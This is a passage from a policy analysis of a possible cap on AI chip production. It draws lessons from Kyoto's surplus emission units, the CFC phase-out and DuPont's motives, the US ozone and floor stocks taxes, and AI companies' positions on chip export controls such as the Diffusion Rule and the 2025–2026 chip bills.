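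Most of the likely buyers then left the market. Australia, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Monaco said they would not buy or use other countries' old units, and the EU said its climate legislation did not allow the use of carried-over units.

Another rule dealt with new hot air by requiring each country to cancel any part of its 2013 to 2020 allocation that exceeded eight times its average yearly emissions in 2008 to 2010. Kollmuss gives the example of a country that emitted 1,500 tonnes in 1990 and accepted a target of 80% of that amount. It would receive 9,600 units for the eight years. If its emissions averaged 1,000 tonnes a year in 2008 to 2010, it could keep 8,000 units and would have to cancel the other 1,600.

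This rule in effect replaced the 1990 baseline with a recent one for any country whose target was too easy. Kollmuss estimated that it would cancel 3.6 billion units and turn an expected surplus of 2.7 billion into a shortage of 2.2 billion. Ukraine alone would lose 2.5 billion. Ukraine rejected any limit on this "legitimately acquired sovereign property" in a footnote to its target, which appears in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013). Belarus and Kazakhstan, which would also have had large surpluses, joined Ukraine in threatening not to ratify the new targets.

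After Poland had blocked a common EU position for three years, the final compromise treated the EU more leniently by applying the cancellation rule to it as a whole. Some members' shortages offset others' surpluses, so the EU had to cancel nothing. If the rule had applied to each member separately, they would together have lost more than 2.7 billion units. The amendment containing the rule took effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

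### A weakness or the price of Russian participation

Kollmuss calculated that the surplus of 13 billion units, if fully used, would have let countries with new targets avoid any further cuts until well after 2020.

Hot air seems to have had much less effect in the first period. Shishlov and colleagues found that the participating countries together emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed. Hot air accounted for 2.2 billion of this, so the countries would narrowly have met their combined target without it. Emissions in the EU and Japan were at least 20% below the central projections that forecasters made after 1997, according to Climate Strategies, a climate research network. Those countries evidently made changes at home rather than relying only on Russian and Ukrainian units, although the recession after 2008 also helped them.

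Countries met the treaty's combined target so easily partly because the United States and Canada were not among them. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that including those two countries would have reduced the margin below the target by 1 billion tonnes a year. Subtracting the hot air as well gives a shortfall of 0.8 billion tonnes a year. Governments facing a real shortage might have cut emissions further, but the treaty would have been much harder to comply with.

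Defenders of the surplus can argue that the treaty would never have taken effect without it. The protocol required ratification by countries that had produced at least 55% of developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% and Russia about 17%, so once the Americans withdrew, the others could not reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the treaty took effect the following February. Officials close to the talks told Bellona, an environmental group, that Russia had delayed while it calculated how much it would earn from carbon trading.

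This argument explains why Russia ratified in 2004 better than it explains the targets set in 1997. When negotiators set the targets, they expected the United States to join, and Russia did not yet have a veto. Russia also had other reasons to ratify. In May 2004 the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said that this would help the treaty's chances.

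The surplus also failed to keep Russia in. During negotiations for the 2009 Copenhagen summit, the Dutch environmental agency PBL warned that Russia might leave if other countries cancelled its spare units. In December 2010, two years before the Doha limits, Russia announced that it did not intend to accept a new target, even though the rules still let it carry over all its spare units. The surplus probably helped bring Russia in, but a smaller one that expired in 2012 might have done so too. It would also have spared the other countries years of argument over whether Russia and Ukraine owned the leftover units.

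### Choosing a baseline for AI chips

A chip treaty would also need the largest compute holders to join, and each would favor the baseline that gave it the largest share. In an invented example, countries A, B and C hold the following amounts of computing capacity and agree to divide new production in proportion to past holdings.

| Country | Units held in 2024 | Units held in 2026 | Share, 2024 baseline | Share, 2026 baseline | Share, average of both years' holdings |
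|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 62.5% | 66.7% | 65.6% |
| B | 10 | 15 | 31.3% | 16.7% | 20.5% |
| C | 2 | 15 | 6.3% | 16.7% | 13.9% |

B would argue for 2024. It could say that it invested early and that the others should not profit from a recent buying spree. C would argue for 2026, because a 2024 baseline would tie it to a year when it had hardly begun to build. A would also gain a little from 2026, so the largest holder and a fast-growing latecomer would be on the same side.

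Suppose the cap allows 30 new units a year. B would receive 9.4 of them under a 2024 baseline but only 5 under a 2026 baseline. The later baseline would give A 1.3 more units and C 3.1 more. If each unit is 100,000 chips, B would lose about 440,000 chips a year. In the earlier valuation example, the right to buy a chip at its ordinary price was worth $36,800 under a cap, so the later baseline would cost B about $16 billion a year.

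With a 2024 baseline, B might be in Russia's position. If its companies had stopped growing and could use only 5 new units a year, B would have spare rights to 4.4 units, which A and C would have to buy from it. Unlike Russia, B would easily find buyers for its surplus, because the cap would make new chips scarce.

The three countries would also have to agree on what counts as a country's holding. Kyoto counted emissions in the country where they occurred. If a chip treaty counted chips the same way, a country that hosted foreign companies' data centers would get a large share, and those companies' home countries would object. Counting chips by owner would favor the United States, whose cloud companies run data centers worldwide.

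### Buying before the deadline

If governments announce early in 2026 that holdings at the end of the year will decide everyone's share of new chips, each chip bought before then also raises its owner's share. Suppose C buys 5 extra units and nobody else changes their plans. C then holds 20 of 95 units, and its share rises from 16.7% to 21.1%. This gives it the right to buy about 1.3 more new units every year, or about 5.3 more over four years.

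A and B would expect this. If all three countries increased their holdings by a third, their shares would stay the same, but the world would have 120 units installed instead of 90. If B held back while the others bought, its share would fall to 13%. Every country would therefore have a reason to buy more, even though, if all of them did, none would gain share and the total computing capacity that the cap was supposed to restrain would grow.

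Chinese technology companies stocked up on AI chips when they expected a limit. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, and Nvidia began selling a slower version, the A800, to Chinese buyers. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, partly because they feared tighter rules. The US government restricted the A800 that October. A month later Tencent told investors that it had enough chips in stock to develop its AI model for at least a couple more generations.

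These companies would have ordered many chips in 2023 anyway, because demand for AI was growing quickly. They were trying to secure chips for their own use and had no quota to gain. A baseline date would add the quota as a second motive, so the rush could be larger. However, chipmakers can't expand production much within a few months. If their factories were already full, a rush would mostly raise prices and move chips from poorer buyers to richer ones. In the example, A would be best placed to outbid the others.

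### Comparing the remedies

Governments could weaken the incentive to buy early by changing how they calculate the shares. The table shows each country's share under several rules and how much C would gain by buying 5 extra units before the end of 2026. For the population rule, A has 300 million people, B has 100 million and C has 600 million.

| Rule | A | B | C | C's gain from buying early (percentage points) |
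|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 holdings | 62.5% | 31.3% | 6.3% | 0 |
| 2026 holdings | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 4.4 |
| Average of both years' holdings | 65.6% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 3.4 |
| Average of both years' shares | 64.6% | 24.0% | 11.5% | 2.2 |
| Population | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 |
| 2026 holdings, after a 20% reserve for countries without chips | 53.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 3.5 |

A past baseline year removes the incentive to rush, since nobody can buy chips in a year that is over. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used 1986 as its baseline for CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. But the date has to come before buyers took the cap seriously. If governments spent 2026 negotiating and everyone expected them to choose that year, buyers would rush even without an announcement. An older date reduces this risk but is less likely to reflect what countries now hold. In the example, total holdings nearly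 triple in two years, so even a two-year-old baseline would badly underestimate C. Officials would also need reliable records of who held what, which they wouldn't have for smuggled chips.

Averaging several years is a natural compromise, and Iceland based its first fishing quotas on several years of catches. For chips, the result depends on the method of averaging. If governments average the holdings, 2026 counts for almost three times as much as 2024 because there were many more chips by then, and C keeps about three-quarters of its reward for buying early. If they average each year's shares instead, both years count equally and the reward falls by half, so B would prefer this method and C the first.

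Shares based on population would give nobody a reason to stockpile, but it would be hard to get A to sign, because it holds two-thirds of the chips and would receive less than a third of new production. If countries could trade their rights, A could buy more from C, and the rule would mainly decide which countries were paid for scarce rights. A government that saw chips as vital to its security might refuse to depend on such purchases. Shares based on need would give each government a reason to exaggerate its needs, and outsiders could not easily check a forecast of how many chips its hospitals or universities would use.

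Any rule based on past holdings gives nothing to a country that had no chips. A reserve for such countries would correct this while letting the incumbents keep most of their share. In the table, a 20% reserve would set aside 6 of the 30 new units each year, and A would still get 16. Governments would have to decide when a country had received enough to leave the reserve, and whether it could resell its chips. A poor country without the electricity to run them might do better to sell them. If most countries did so, the reserve would spread the windfall more widely, but the chips would still end up with A.

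## The CFC phase-out: industry support for a cap and a tax on existing stocks

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and aerosol cans. They destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields the Earth from harmful ultraviolet radiation. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production in stages from its 1986 level. DuPont, the world's largest producer, supported the treaty after resisting limits for more than a decade. The US government gave producers their quotas for free and then taxed the chemicals, including stocks that dealers had bought before the tax began. A chip cap could also attract support from companies that gain from it, and the CFC tax is a close precedent for taxing them.

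### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations. He expected companies to welcome his help in getting rid of expensive rules, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed. Yandle explained their fear in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) by comparing them to supporters of the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays.

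Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day each week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. The bootleggers could hardly argue for them in public, but they had money that politicians needed to win elections. The two groups didn't have to cooperate or even approve of each other. Regulators were content too, because a rule that closes every bar is easy to enforce.

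Yandle thought industries often want regulators to protect them from competition, new technology and financial losses. His oldest example is the weavers of medieval London, who got a clause into Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to match London's standard dimensions. Such rules tend to last because their supporters have fought hard for them. But a new technology can break up the coalition that supports a rule by making the rule a burden on the companies it once protected.

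Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), called his original theory "perhaps novel but crude". The theory is easy to apply too freely, because almost every rule makes money for somebody, and a company that profits from a rule may also sincerely believe in it. A company's reaction to different versions of the rule is better evidence of its motives. A bootlegger would support closing the bars on Sundays but oppose a police crackdown on illegal liquor, while a Baptist would want both. If a company supports only the measures it profits from and resists others with the same public purpose, profit is probably an important motive. The timing of its support can also be evidence, especially if its financial prospects and the scientific evidence changed at different times.

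### How DuPont came to support limits

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were rising into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine that destroyed ozone. DuPont then had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It helped pay for research on the theory and promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a serious danger, but argued that regulation should wait. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont's customers acted before the government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in aerosols, other large companies followed, and the US government then banned most such uses.

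European governments rejected a similar ban, so their producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols. DuPont and other US producers lost about 20% of the world market because of the American ban, which left them with too many factories. Inflation-adjusted CFC prices hardly changed for more than a decade. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses, and DuPont helped organize an industry group to oppose the proposal. When new scientific reports lowered the estimates of ozone loss, DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

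The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived public alarm. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tested. DuPont's managers accepted their advice that production should not rise above its current level. In September 1986, the company announced that it would support international limits.

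DuPont still wanted the change to be slow. Its officials preferred to end production over twenty to thirty years, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted to end it within ten. The treaty that governments signed in September 1987 required a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The letter is quoted in *Du Pont*, a campaign group's account of the company. Later that month, an international scientific panel, whose only industry member was McFarland, reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March, DuPont promised to phase out the most damaging CFCs completely.

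### Profit, foreign competition and science

Limits on CFCs would create a market for DuPont's substitutes, which it expected to sell at five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. The substitutes were harder to make, so DuPont would face fewer competitors and could hope for better margins. Its scientists had found several possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but Heckert later wrote that they "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Only governments could take the cheaper CFCs off the market. Refrigerator buyers would barely notice the increase, because the chemical accounted for a small part of a refrigerator's price.

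A cap could also raise DuPont's profit on the CFCs it still made. Suppose a company sells 100 million pounds a year at 70 cents a pound, and each pound costs 60 cents to make. It earns $10 million. If a cap cuts its sales to 80 million pounds but the price rises to $1.20, it earns $48 million. Producers could get the same result by forming a cartel, but cartels are usually illegal and members are tempted to cheat by selling more. Under the treaty, governments would set and enforce the quotas.

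DuPont needed CFCs to disappear so that it could sell substitutes, but it could earn more from CFCs only if the limits stayed tight without becoming a ban. Its promise to stop production completely suggests that substitutes mattered more. The promise is not conclusive, because a decade-long phase-out would let DuPont collect high CFC prices first. The company also expected safety tests on its leading substitute to take at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. A holder of AI chips might have no substitute to sell, in which case it would want the scarcity to continue.

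DuPont also supported a treaty because it feared stricter American rules. Steed and Kevin Fay, who ran the industry group, thought Congress or the EPA would impose tough limits unless companies acted. DuPont had already seen European producers benefit from a ban that applied only in the United States. A treaty would bind the Europeans too, and DuPont's support depended on assurances that the text would not favor them.

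DuPont said it had followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision in March 1988. That may be true of the meetings, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the company had already committed to substitutes in 1986 and knew that the new findings would bring stricter rules.

Profit alone can't explain when DuPont changed its position. CFCs had been earning little since the late 1970s and the company already knew of possible substitutes, yet it opposed further limits until the ozone hole changed both the politics and its scientists' forecasts. Nor is the science enough to explain why DuPont worked so hard for rules that would also bind its European rivals. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, conclude that the treaty needed public fear, scientific evidence and commercial incentives. Smith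 (1998) describes DuPont as lobbying for a quick and stronger agreement between 1986 and 1988, but Heckert's letter and the company's preference for a long transition fit better with a company that wanted a treaty but not a strict one, at least until March 1988.

DuPont's later conduct provides some evidence that it supported regulation for profit, the "bootlegger's" motive. In 1990 it resisted limits on HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do, which it hoped would meet up to 40% of future demand for CFC-like products. In 1991 its executives urged the EPA to end CFC production sooner. But DuPont could reasonably argue that companies would keep using CFCs if they could not buy HCFCs. It had also accepted controls on the worst HCFCs by 1991, so it was not simply defending every product it sold.

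DuPont made less money from the treaty than it had hoped. Electronics companies replaced the CFC they used for cleaning with water-based methods or stopped cleaning the parts, which cut into DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC business. Congress also set an end date for HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production. Small producers, especially in developing countries, did worse because they lacked the technology to make the new chemicals, and governments rejected a proposal for mandatory licensing.

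### Free quotas for producers

In August 1988 the EPA divided the right to produce and sell CFCs in the United States among existing companies in proportion to their 1986 levels. The table gives the annual allowances for domestic sales, taken from the FTC's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988).

| Company | Allowance (million kg) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 139.4 | 45.9% |
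| Allied-Signal | 74.0 | 24.4% |
| Pennwalt | 38.2 | 12.6% |
| Kaiser Chemical | 27.6 | 9.1% |
| Racon | 13.5 | 4.4% |
| Eight importers | 11.0 | 3.6% |

Companies could trade allowances, so a newcomer could enter the market by buying some from an existing producer. The EPA chose this system because it was clearly legal and easy to run with so few companies, but it recognized that giving allowances away could create large windfalls. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty* reported that agency officials thought producers could make $7.2 billion in added profits. If those profits were divided in proportion to allowances, DuPont would receive about $3.3 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* put the company's CFC sales at about $600 million a year.

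The estimate depended on how much buyers would pay as supplies shrank. FTC economists noted that the windfall could be smaller if customers could easily switch to other products or if factories became much less efficient at lower output. They had no evidence that either was true of CFCs.

The EPA worried that the windfall would also delay the switch to substitutes. A producer that introduced a good substitute would reduce demand for CFCs and make its own allowances less valuable. The agency therefore considered charging fees for the allowances or selling them at auction. FTC economists preferred an auction because bidders would reveal what the allowances were worth. To set an accurate fee, the EPA would have to know each producer's costs and the price of every chemical. The economists also suggested that the EPA keep the power to reassign allowances that producers hoarded to drive up prices.

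Opponents of an auction argued that producers needed the windfall to pay for research on substitutes. FTC economists replied that a company could borrow for any project likely to earn a good return. The reply is generally sound, and DuPont had strong reasons to invest in substitutes even without the windfall.

The Justice Department thought the EPA already had the power to hold auctions, but others were less sure. *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues* (Hembra, 1989), testimony for Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, explained that courts usually let an agency charge for a specific service but had often limited the charge to what the service cost the government. A charge on windfalls would depend on what the allowances were worth to the companies, so a court might treat it as a tax that only Congress could impose. If a court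 struck down an auction after it had replaced the quotas, the United States might also break its treaty commitments. Hembra recommended that Congress pass a law to settle the question.

Governments have since made more room for newcomers. The EPA now limits HFCs, another group of CFC substitutes, because they are powerful greenhouse gases. It allocates most allowances based on each company's three highest years of output or use between 2011 and 2019, but gives some to new entrants, according to ACHR News' *EPA Issues HFC Allowances and Penalties for 2025*.

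### The tax on CFCs

A tax on ozone-depleting chemicals became law on 19 December 1989 and took effect thirteen days later. Producers and importers had to pay when they sold or used a chemical:

tax = pounds × base rate × ozone-depletion factor

The factor measures how much damage a pound of the chemical does to the ozone layer compared with a pound of CFC-11, which has a factor of 1. The base rate was $1.37 in 1990 and 1991, about twice the price of the product at the time, according to ILSR, an American research and advocacy group. It rose to $1.67 in 1992, $3.35 in 1993 and $4.35 in 1994. The table combines the 1994 rate with the factors in the Internal Revenue Code's *§ 4682. Definitions and special rules*.

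| Chemical | Typical use | Factor | Tax per pound in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Refrigeration | 1.0 | $4.35 |
| CFC-113 | Cleaning electronics | 0.8 | $3.48 |
| Halon-1301 | Fire extinguishers | 10.0 | $43.50 |
| Methyl chloroform | Industrial solvent | 0.1 | $0.44 |

Congress delayed the full rate for some uses, such as fire extinguishers and insulating foam. In 1993 the tax on a pound of Halon-1301 was only 25 cents. The law still applies, and the base rate has risen by 45 cents a year since 1995, reaching $19.30 in 2026.

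American environmental excise taxes for 1995 came to $1.40 billion after refunds, according to Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*. Petroleum taxes accounted for $552 million. The remaining $850 million or so came from the ozone tax and taxes on other industrial chemicals, so the ozone tax alone raised less than that, from a much smaller quantity of chemicals than companies had sold in 1986.

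The more the cap had already raised prices, the more of the tax came out of producers' windfalls. If a pound of CFC costs 60 cents to make and the cap has pushed its price to $2.00, the producer earns $1.40 a pound. A tax of $1.37 takes nearly all of this, and the price need not rise, because producers can't sell more and buyers will still pay $2.00. But if the cap has raised the price only to $1.00, the producer earns just 40 cents a pound and can't absorb the tax. The price then has to reach at least $1.97, so buyers pay most of the tax and buy less than the cap allows.

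Real prices were probably closer to the second case. If the tax was about twice the price, CFCs were selling for around 69 cents a pound before tax, so producers can't have earned anything like $1.37 a pound from the cap. Maxwell and Briscoe say the tax took some of the revenue DuPont would otherwise have received, and it probably did. The tax also seems to have given customers a strong incentive to stop using CFCs, since demand fell faster than DuPont expected.

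### The charge on existing stocks

A tax on new sales benefits anyone who stocked up before it began. If a distributor bought 10,000 pounds of CFC-12 in December 1989 and the tax then raised the market price by $1.37 a pound, the distributor would make an extra $13,700 without paying any tax. Congress prevented this with a *floor stocks tax*, a one-time charge on goods that businesses already hold when a new tax begins or an existing one rises.

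The floor stocks tax equalled the tax a producer would have owed on the same chemicals that day, less any tax already paid on them. On 1 January 1990, a distributor owed $1.37 for every pound of CFC-12 in stock. When the base rate rose on 1 January 1992, the distributor owed only the additional 30 cents on each pound in stock. Producers and importers did not pay the floor stocks tax because they would pay the ordinary tax when they sold or used their stock.

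Tax Notes' *Sec. 52.4682-4 Floor stocks tax*, which reproduces the Treasury's regulation, defines the holder as whoever had legal title at the first moment of 1 January, even if the chemicals were still in transit. Each holder had to inventory its chemicals as of that moment. It could count its stock on another day and work backward or forward if it had good records of what it had bought, used and sold in between. Holders kept the inventory for tax inspectors instead of filing it with the government.

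In 1990 a business with less than 400 pounds of taxable chemicals owed no tax on them, which spared small repair shops a bill of up to about $550. Once a business reached 400 pounds, it paid tax on its whole stock. The rules treated subsidiaries as separate holders if they had their own tax identification numbers, so a group of companies could hold several times the limit without paying. To prevent this, a chip charge with a similar exemption would need to count the chips of related companies together.

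Congress taxed only chemicals that a business held for sale or for use in making goods for sale. An air-conditioner manufacturer had to pay, as did a car dealer that put refrigerant in the air conditioners of the cars it sold. A supermarket chain that kept refrigerant for its own freezers was exempt, as was a bank that kept chemicals for the fire extinguishers in its computer room. Coolant sealed inside a refrigerator was also exempt, even if the refrigerator was unsold. Other exemptions covered recycled chemicals, most useful mixtures, and chemicals for export.

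### Charging the owners of installed chips

A chip tax with the same exemptions would miss most of the windfall. A server maker would owe tax on the chips in its warehouse, but a developer's own data center would be exempt, like the supermarket's freezers. Chips for rent might also be exempt, because a cloud company sells the use of a chip and keeps the chip. To reach installed chips, a law would have to tax ownership or rental income instead of stock held for sale.

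The charge would also have to distinguish owners who gained from the cap from those who bought their chips at the higher price. The floor stocks tax on CFCs did not. If the cap had raised the price from 69 cents to $2.00 before the tax began, an early buyer would have gained $1.31 a pound and a recent buyer nothing, but both would have owed $1.37. In the earlier chip example, a company that bought at $66,800 after the market had priced in the cap received no windfall, so a flat charge would leave it with a loss. Governments could avoid this by charging whoever owned the chips on a date before anyone expected a cap, even if the owner had since sold them.

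The larger difference is that businesses use up CFCs, while a chip's owner can keep earning income from it. A distributor sells a pound of CFC-12 once and usually knows within months what it earned. A chip owner's windfall builds up over years and depends on how long the cap lasts. If a government taxed away the example's full eight-year gain of $43,100 on the first day and then lifted the cap after two years, it would have taken far more than the owner gained. Many owners would also have to borrow to pay the tax, because they would not yet have received the extra rent.

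An annual charge would avoid both problems. To capture the whole gain in the example, the government would charge nothing in year one, $4,380 in year two and $7,665 in year three, rising to $12,520 in each of years six to eight. The charge would end with the cap. But officials would have to estimate what each chip would have earned without a cap, which would get harder every year. They would also need to leave the owner some of the income from the final three years, or the owner would have no reason to keep the chip running.

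Officials would then have to decide who should pay. The CFC rules charged the legal owner, which was sensible for a distributor that could recover the tax from its customers. But in the earlier example of a chip on a five-year lease at a fixed rent, the tenant received $23,700 of the gain and the owner $19,300. If the owner were charged for the full $43,100, it would be worse off than without a cap, while the tenant would keep its whole windfall.

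## AI companies' positions on limits to compute

DuPont backed limits on CFCs partly because it expected to profit from them. It is harder to tell whether AI companies would back a chip cap for the same reason, because no government has adopted one. AI companies have taken positions on related measures, such as export limits, calls to slow AI development and restrictions on data centers. In the statements described here, no company asks governments to limit global production of AI chips. A company could support all of these related measures and still oppose a production cap, which would restrict its own purchases too.

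### What a holder could gain or lose

Suppose a company owns one million chips and plans to buy another million. In the earlier example, a cap raised an installed chip's value over five years by about $23,700, so the company would gain $23.7 billion on the chips it has. If the cap blocked all its purchases, it would lose the profit it expected on the second million:

net gain = chips held × $23,700 − chips it can no longer buy × expected profit per chip

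Profit here means what remains after the cost of the chip, its running costs and a normal return on the investment. A company that only rents out chips in a competitive market might expect a profit of $3,000 a chip, so the cap would leave it $20.7 billion better off. An AI developer that expected to make $40,000 a chip by selling AI services would be $16.3 billion worse off. The company in the example should favor the cap only if it expected a profit of less than $23,700 a chip.

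The company's position depends heavily on how many chips it planned to buy. If it planned to buy three million, it would oppose the cap unless it expected a profit of less than $7,900 per chip, but that threshold would rise to $94,800 if it planned to buy only 250,000. Support should therefore come from companies that have many chips and modest plans to buy more. A developer that rents chips by the month has nothing to gain from the cap and would probably oppose it firmly.

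A chipmaker's interest is different. Suppose a chip costs Nvidia $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000, but would sell for $66,800 under a cap. Nvidia's profit per chip would rise from $20,000 to $56,800, so it could sell almost 65% fewer chips before its total profit fell. Governments would need to let it charge that price, and its suppliers would probably demand a share of the extra profit. An export ban takes away some of Nvidia's customers without making chips scarcer for the rest, so Nvidia's opposition to such bans is weak evidence of how it would respond to a cap.

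### Who owns, rents and sells chips

Companies rarely publish how many chips they have, so the table includes estimates by the research firm Omdia of how many of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation) four companies bought in 2024. The Financial Times published the estimates in December of that year.

| Company | Where its computing power comes from | What it sells | Hopper chips bought in 2024 |
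|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its own designs | Chips | – |
| Microsoft | Owns and leases | Chip time | 485,000 |
| Amazon | Owns, including its own designs | Chip time | 196,000 |
| Google | Owns, mostly its own designs | Chip time and some chips | 169,000 |
| Meta | Owns and leases | Mainly advertising | 224,000 |
| Oracle | Owns and leases | Chip time | – |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Owns | Chip time and AI services | – |
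| OpenAI | Mostly rents | AI services | – |
| Anthropic | Mostly rents | AI services | – |

The estimates are two years old and leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, so they are a poor guide to who holds the most compute today. The 84% rise in spending on data centers and equipment by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta is a clearer sign of growth. Companies expanding that fast probably have more to lose on future purchases than a company that has finished building.

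OpenAI and Anthropic would keep part of any windfall until their long-term contracts ended, but both want far more chips than they have, so they would probably oppose a cap.

### The Diffusion Rule

The closest real test is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It set national quotas for AI chips and gave large American cloud companies a way to avoid them. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, days before companies had to comply.

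Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) explain in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that the AI diffusion rule put countries into three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could bring chips into any of those countries without a quota. Sales to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained effectively banned. Every other country, including Singapore, India and Malaysia, could install up to the equivalent of 49,901 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if its government signed a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per customer per year did not count toward this limit.

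The quota limited total computing capacity, so more powerful chips used it up faster. A country could fill it with 49,901 H100s or 13,166 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. The rule also discouraged companies from rushing to buy during the 120 days before they had to comply, because anything shipped after 13 January already counted against the quota.

A company from a top-tier country could apply for a status that let it build in middle-tier countries without using their quotas. The company had to keep at least 75% of its computing capacity in the top tier and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. An American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s could therefore put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, well above Malaysia's basic quota. A Malaysian company would have to compete for part of that quota or get a separate authorization.

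*Regulatory capture* happens when companies get regulators to serve their interests instead of the public's. Patel and colleagues called the rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". They argued that the three companies would benefit from the rule, but didn't show that the companies had asked for it.

Those companies publicly objected to the rule, even though they stood to gain from it. Before it came out, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members included Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, urged the administration not to rush it. Google told the White House in March 2025 that the rule would place a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, first said the company could comply, then asked the new administration to loosen the limits on middle-tier countries. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Reportedly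 Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, cites Smith's warning that customers who couldn't get American technology would turn to other suppliers, which might speed up the growth of China's chip industry.

Nvidia and Oracle opposed the rule outright. OpenAI proposed keeping the three tiers but admitting more countries to the top one.

The diffusion rule's strongest support came from Anthropic, which rents most of its chips. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) asked the government to keep the rule and strengthen it, mainly because of smuggling and competition with China. The company predicted that by 2027, countries limited to older chips could face training costs ten times those of countries with current ones. Anthropic also wanted the coming expansion of AI infrastructure to happen "in America and by American firms". It was arguing for keeping chips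 from rivals while building more at home, and a worldwide production cap would prevent that domestic expansion.

The rule gave Microsoft, Amazon and Google a privileged position, but they did not lead the campaign for it, which suggests that such a position is not enough to win a company's support. They may have thought the foreign customers they would lose were worth more than the advantage they would gain over foreign competitors. Compliance was also demanding, with security requirements and approval from four government departments.

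The rule is a weaker test of whether companies want chips to be scarce. Patel and colleagues thought it might not reduce total chip shipments much, because companies could build in the United States and allied countries instead. Chips already in Malaysia might have become more valuable, but most of the American companies' chips were in the United States, where the supply could have increased.

### The GAIN AI Act and the chip bills of 2026

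The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill by Senator Jim Banks, would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got the measure removed from the annual defense bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that Banks put Nvidia's spending at $5 million.

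The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft supported the bill publicly and Amazon supported it privately. Anthropic also supported it. The bill would have increased the supply of chips in the United States, which tends to lower rents, so a cloud company that cared most about the value of its old chips should have opposed it. Microsoft and Amazon seem to have cared more about the chips they wanted to buy.

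Congress returned to the subject in 2026 with three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft with a permanent ban, so negotiators may have shortened the ban. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location tracking or another way to monitor where they are. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including lithography and etching tools (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026).

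On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

The MATCH Act comes closest to limiting chip production, but it would do so only in China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would leave Nvidia free to sell the same chips to other buyers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. If Congress stopped sales on that scale and factories kept producing chips, more would be available to buyers elsewhere.

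Kasanmascheff reports that Anthropic publicly supported all three bills. Curi (2026) first reported, in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, that Anthropic left the trade group ITI in September. ITI had been trying to soften the bills and argued that they would damage the American technology industry. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* notes that the bills could also hurt Microsoft and OpenAI, which were trying to build data centers abroad. Anthropic's departure showed that a trade group's position is weak evidence of what any one member wants.

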